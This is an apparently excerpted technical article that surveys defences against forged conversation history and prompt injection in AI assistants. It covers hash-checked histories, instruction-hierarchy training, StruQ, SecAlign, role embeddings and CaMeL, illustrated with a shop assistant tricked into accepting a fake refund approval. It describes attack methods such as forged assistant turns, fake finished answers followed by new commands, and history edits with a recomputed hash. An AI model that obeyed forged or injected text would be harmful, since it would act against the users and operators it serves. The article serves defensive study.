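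OpenAI can also return reasoning in encrypted form, for callers who don't want OpenAI to store the conversation. A description quoted in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)* presents this as a way to keep reasoning across turns and doesn't mention protecting the assistant's visible messages.

### A test of history checks

Giovanny and colleagues also tested how well integrity checks work, and tried to prove what the checks can and can't catch. Their attacker can write to at least one of three places: the stored history, retrieved material or the current prompt. The attacker knows how the defences work but has no keys and no access to the model's internals. They assume the software that stores the hashes can be trusted.

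The software stores a hash of the history at the end of each turn. Before the next turn, it recomputes the hash and restores the last good copy of the history if the two hashes differ. It also compares each piece of retrieved material with a register of expected sources and roles. A filter checks the current prompt for commands intended to override other instructions.

According to the coverage theorem, the history check blocks every attack on stored history that needs only one change in one place, the source check blocks every such attack on retrieved material, and neither check flags a clean conversation. The claim about retrieved material holds only when the forgery shows up in the record of its source, so the source check would miss a forgery on a trusted website that an attacker has taken over.

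Much of this follows from the definitions, since a hash changes when the text does. The negative results are more informative. The researchers argue, but don't formally prove, that no check outside the model can catch every override in the current prompt without also flagging legitimate instructions. A second theorem covers attacks split into pieces that are each harmless alone. The checks flagged nothing in 120 conversations built this way. When a false claim was spread over ten pieces, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted it in 34.1% of turns.

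The history check caught all 126 alterations on each of two models and flagged none of 600 clean conversations. If the true false-alarm rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ clean conversations would be $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p \approx 3/n$, so the result puts the rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But a hash comparison doesn't depend on the model, so these trials mostly confirm that the researchers implemented it correctly.

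The check caught none of the 20 attacks in which the attacker changed the history and then stored a new hash to match. Giovanny and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the stored hashes, so their guarantee doesn't cover these attacks. A message authentication code would catch them, because the attacker couldn't compute a new tag without the key.

Detecting the forgeries had little effect on how often the models accepted the false claim, because the forgeries rarely worked anyway. The table shows the share of turns in which each model accepted the claim.

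| Model | What the attacker changed | No defence | With history check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | an earlier factual statement | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | earlier reasoning | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | an earlier factual statement | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | earlier reasoning | 5.6% | 4.7% |

By contrast, Gemini accepted a claim 94.0% of the time when the current prompt contained an instruction to treat it as true. These figures are some evidence against the idea that models accept whatever is presented as their own words. They may not apply to the shop, because the false claims concerned matters of knowledge, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. Nothing in its training would contradict a claim that it had approved a refund for order 1042.

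The defended runs were also slower, by a median of 12% on Gemini and 14% on GLM (about 3.3 seconds a turn). Both slowdowns exceeded the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. The hashing takes microseconds, so much of the delay may have come from variation in the providers' response times.

### Training models to rank roles

Checks on the history don't help when text arrives under the right label and the model obeys it anyway, so developers also train models to give each role a different level of authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) sets out this approach. It ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool results. If a model followed this ranking reliably, a forged assistant turn couldn't authorise anything the user wasn't already allowed to authorise.

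They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-ranked text either fitted the higher-ranked instructions or conflicted with them. When it conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if the conflicting text weren't there. With $x$ for the legitimate input and $z$ for the conflicting text, the aim is

$$p(y \mid x, z) \approx p(y \mid x)$$

for every reply $y$.

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published the same year, combines training with control over the markers. Its software separates instructions from data with reserved tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers also trained small open models on examples with commands hidden in the data, and rewarded answers that ignored the commands. In one attack they tested, which closely resembles a forged assistant turn, the data contains a fake answer to the user's request, as though the model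 had finished, followed by a new instruction. According to Giovanny and colleagues, StruQ reduced this attack's success rate from 96% to 0%.

SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model away from the bad answer. Each example has an input $x$ containing an injected command, a reply $y_w$ that does what the user asked, and a reply $y_l$ that obeys the injection. The loss is

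$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is a copy of it from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. The researchers reported attack success rates below 10%, including for some attacks that were more sophisticated than those in the training data.

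Such figures tend not to hold when an attacker studies the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ye and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models resist injections by memorising known attacks. For example, a model that has learned to refuse any request for a credentials file can refuse one in a web page without identifying the text as tool output.

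Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned models to treat system and user text differently, then varied features that usually go along with role. The models had learned to rely partly on the type of task and partly on how close an instruction was to the start of the input. System messages nearly always come first, so a model that follows whatever comes first will seem to distinguish roles. Ye and colleagues used probes to find the same weakness in gpt-oss-20b.

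Adding training examples that break one shortcut helped with that shortcut, but the models could still learn others. The researchers therefore changed the position numbers that a model receives with its tokens. They left a gap in the numbering between the system and user text, so a user token in position $t$ got the number $t + d$ for some fixed $d$. The order within each role stays the same, and the jump gives the model another signal of where the role changes. This improved role separation without much loss on ordinary tasks.

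Results from 2026 show that training still protects models unevenly. In the test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 ignored nearly all of the injected commands but often treated planted data as true. Most of the newer models that Edelman and colleagues tested nearly always followed harmless commands written to look like a user's. Training seems to have made models good at refusing commands that look like attacks. That helps the shop, but a polite, plausible note about an approved refund doesn't look like an attack.

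### A label that text can't change

The software assigns the position numbers that create the gap, so nothing a customer types can alter them. Other researchers have built a separate channel for roles on the same principle.

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In most models it looks up the same embedding for a word wherever the word came from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second embedding for the role:

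$$x_t = E[w_t] + S[r_t]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token, $r_t$ is its role, $E$ is the ordinary embedding table, and $S$ is a small table, learned in training, with one entry per role. Every token's embedding then includes its role, whereas a role marker appears only once, at the start of the turn. In the paper's experiments, this made models more robust to injected instructions and slightly better at following legitimate ones.

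ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes only between instructions and data, and needs no extra table. It leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data:

$$x_t = \begin{cases} E[w_t] & \text{if token } t \text{ is part of an instruction} \\ R\,E[w_t] & \text{if token } t \text{ is data} \end{cases}$$

The rotation $R$ takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. If a word's embedding began with 0.3 and 0.8, its data version would begin with −0.8 and 0.3. The length stays the same because $a^2 + b^2$ does. The two versions are at right angles, since

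$$a \cdot (-b) + b \cdot a = 0$$

for every pair. A word in a tool result therefore enters the model pointing in a different direction from the same word in an instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning with this change, models separated instructions from data better than normally built ones, even without examples of attacks in their training.

With either design, the model's input is a sequence of tokens and a matching sequence of roles. One message containing forged turns therefore no longer produces the same input as three real messages, even if the tokeniser parses typed markers. The tokens are the same in both cases, but in the forgery every token of the customer's message has the user label, including the sentence approving the refund. The customer can choose any $w_t$ but cannot set $r_t$. A model's next-token probabilities can now differ between the two conversations, which was impossible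 when the inputs were identical.

A role embedding is correct only if the software assigns the right role. If a caller writes an assistant turn, the software will give it the assistant's embedding, just as it now gives it the assistant's marker. In the case where ChatGPT's platform delivered an app's message as the user's, role embeddings would have labelled every token of that message as the user's. A developer also still has to train the model to use the label, and style may continue to influence the model's later layers.

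In principle, a server that can authenticate the assistant turns it generated could give caller-written ones a separate embedding. The model would then have evidence of where each assistant turn came from, and honest developers could keep their sample dialogues. ASIDE's two categories are too coarse for this because they don't distinguish the assistant's earlier replies from anyone else's text.

### Limits on what an agent can do

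The shop can also assume that its assistant will sometimes accept a forged turn as real, and limit the damage. The simplest way is to have the refund function check the order database and ignore the conversation. Even if a forged turn led the assistant to treat a refund as one it had already approved, the function would reject it if the order didn't qualify.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents in general. Its system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. One model receives the user's request, never reads retrieved text, and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The other extracts information from the retrieved text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

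In CaMeL, the model that plans the steps would never read the courier's note with its false database lookup. The program calls the real database, and the false record can't replace that call because the software keeps its own record of which tools have run. If the program also takes a value from the note, such as the delivery date, the software marks it as the courier's. The shop could then forbid any refund that depends on a value from a courier.

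On AgentDojo, agents using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantees cover which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but not whether what it reports is true, so a summary of the courier's note can still repeat the courier's lie. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets false values through.

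Rules that are too strict also block permitted work. Giovanny and colleagues cite tests by Lan and colleagues (2026) in which the amount of permitted work an agent completed varied about fivefold depending on how the system enforced its limits. Refusing everything suspicious reduced that work the most, while applying rules at the point of action preserved most of it.

Limiting the actions a model can take does not prevent harm from the text itself. If a caller forges a history to get dangerous instructions, the model can write them without using any tools.

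### Defences by route

In this table, a caller is someone who can edit the message list but doesn't run the server. Each entry assumes the developer has implemented the defence correctly.

| Defence | Caller writes the history | Text typed into a user message | Text in retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping typed markers | no effect | stops exact forged turns, leaves imitation | stops exact forged turns, leaves imitation |
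| Server-held history | stops forged turns if the server refuses assistant messages from the caller | no effect | no effect |
| Authenticated history | catches edits and reordering, and replays if the server remembers the latest tag | no effect | no effect on text inside a genuine tool result |
| Signed reasoning | protects reasoning, leaves most visible replies open to editing | no effect on imitated reasoning | no effect on imitated reasoning |
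| Training on role authority | may reject harmful content, can't confirm who wrote it | lowers success, less so against attackers who adapt | works well on familiar commands, poorly on false facts |
| Role embeddings or rotation | no effect, because the software labels the forgery as the assistant's | keeps the user label on every token, though the model may not act on it | keeps the data label on every token, though the model may still believe the text |
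| Limits on actions | block forbidden actions, leave harmful text | block forbidden actions, leave harmful text | can stop the data from choosing actions, leave false statements in replies |
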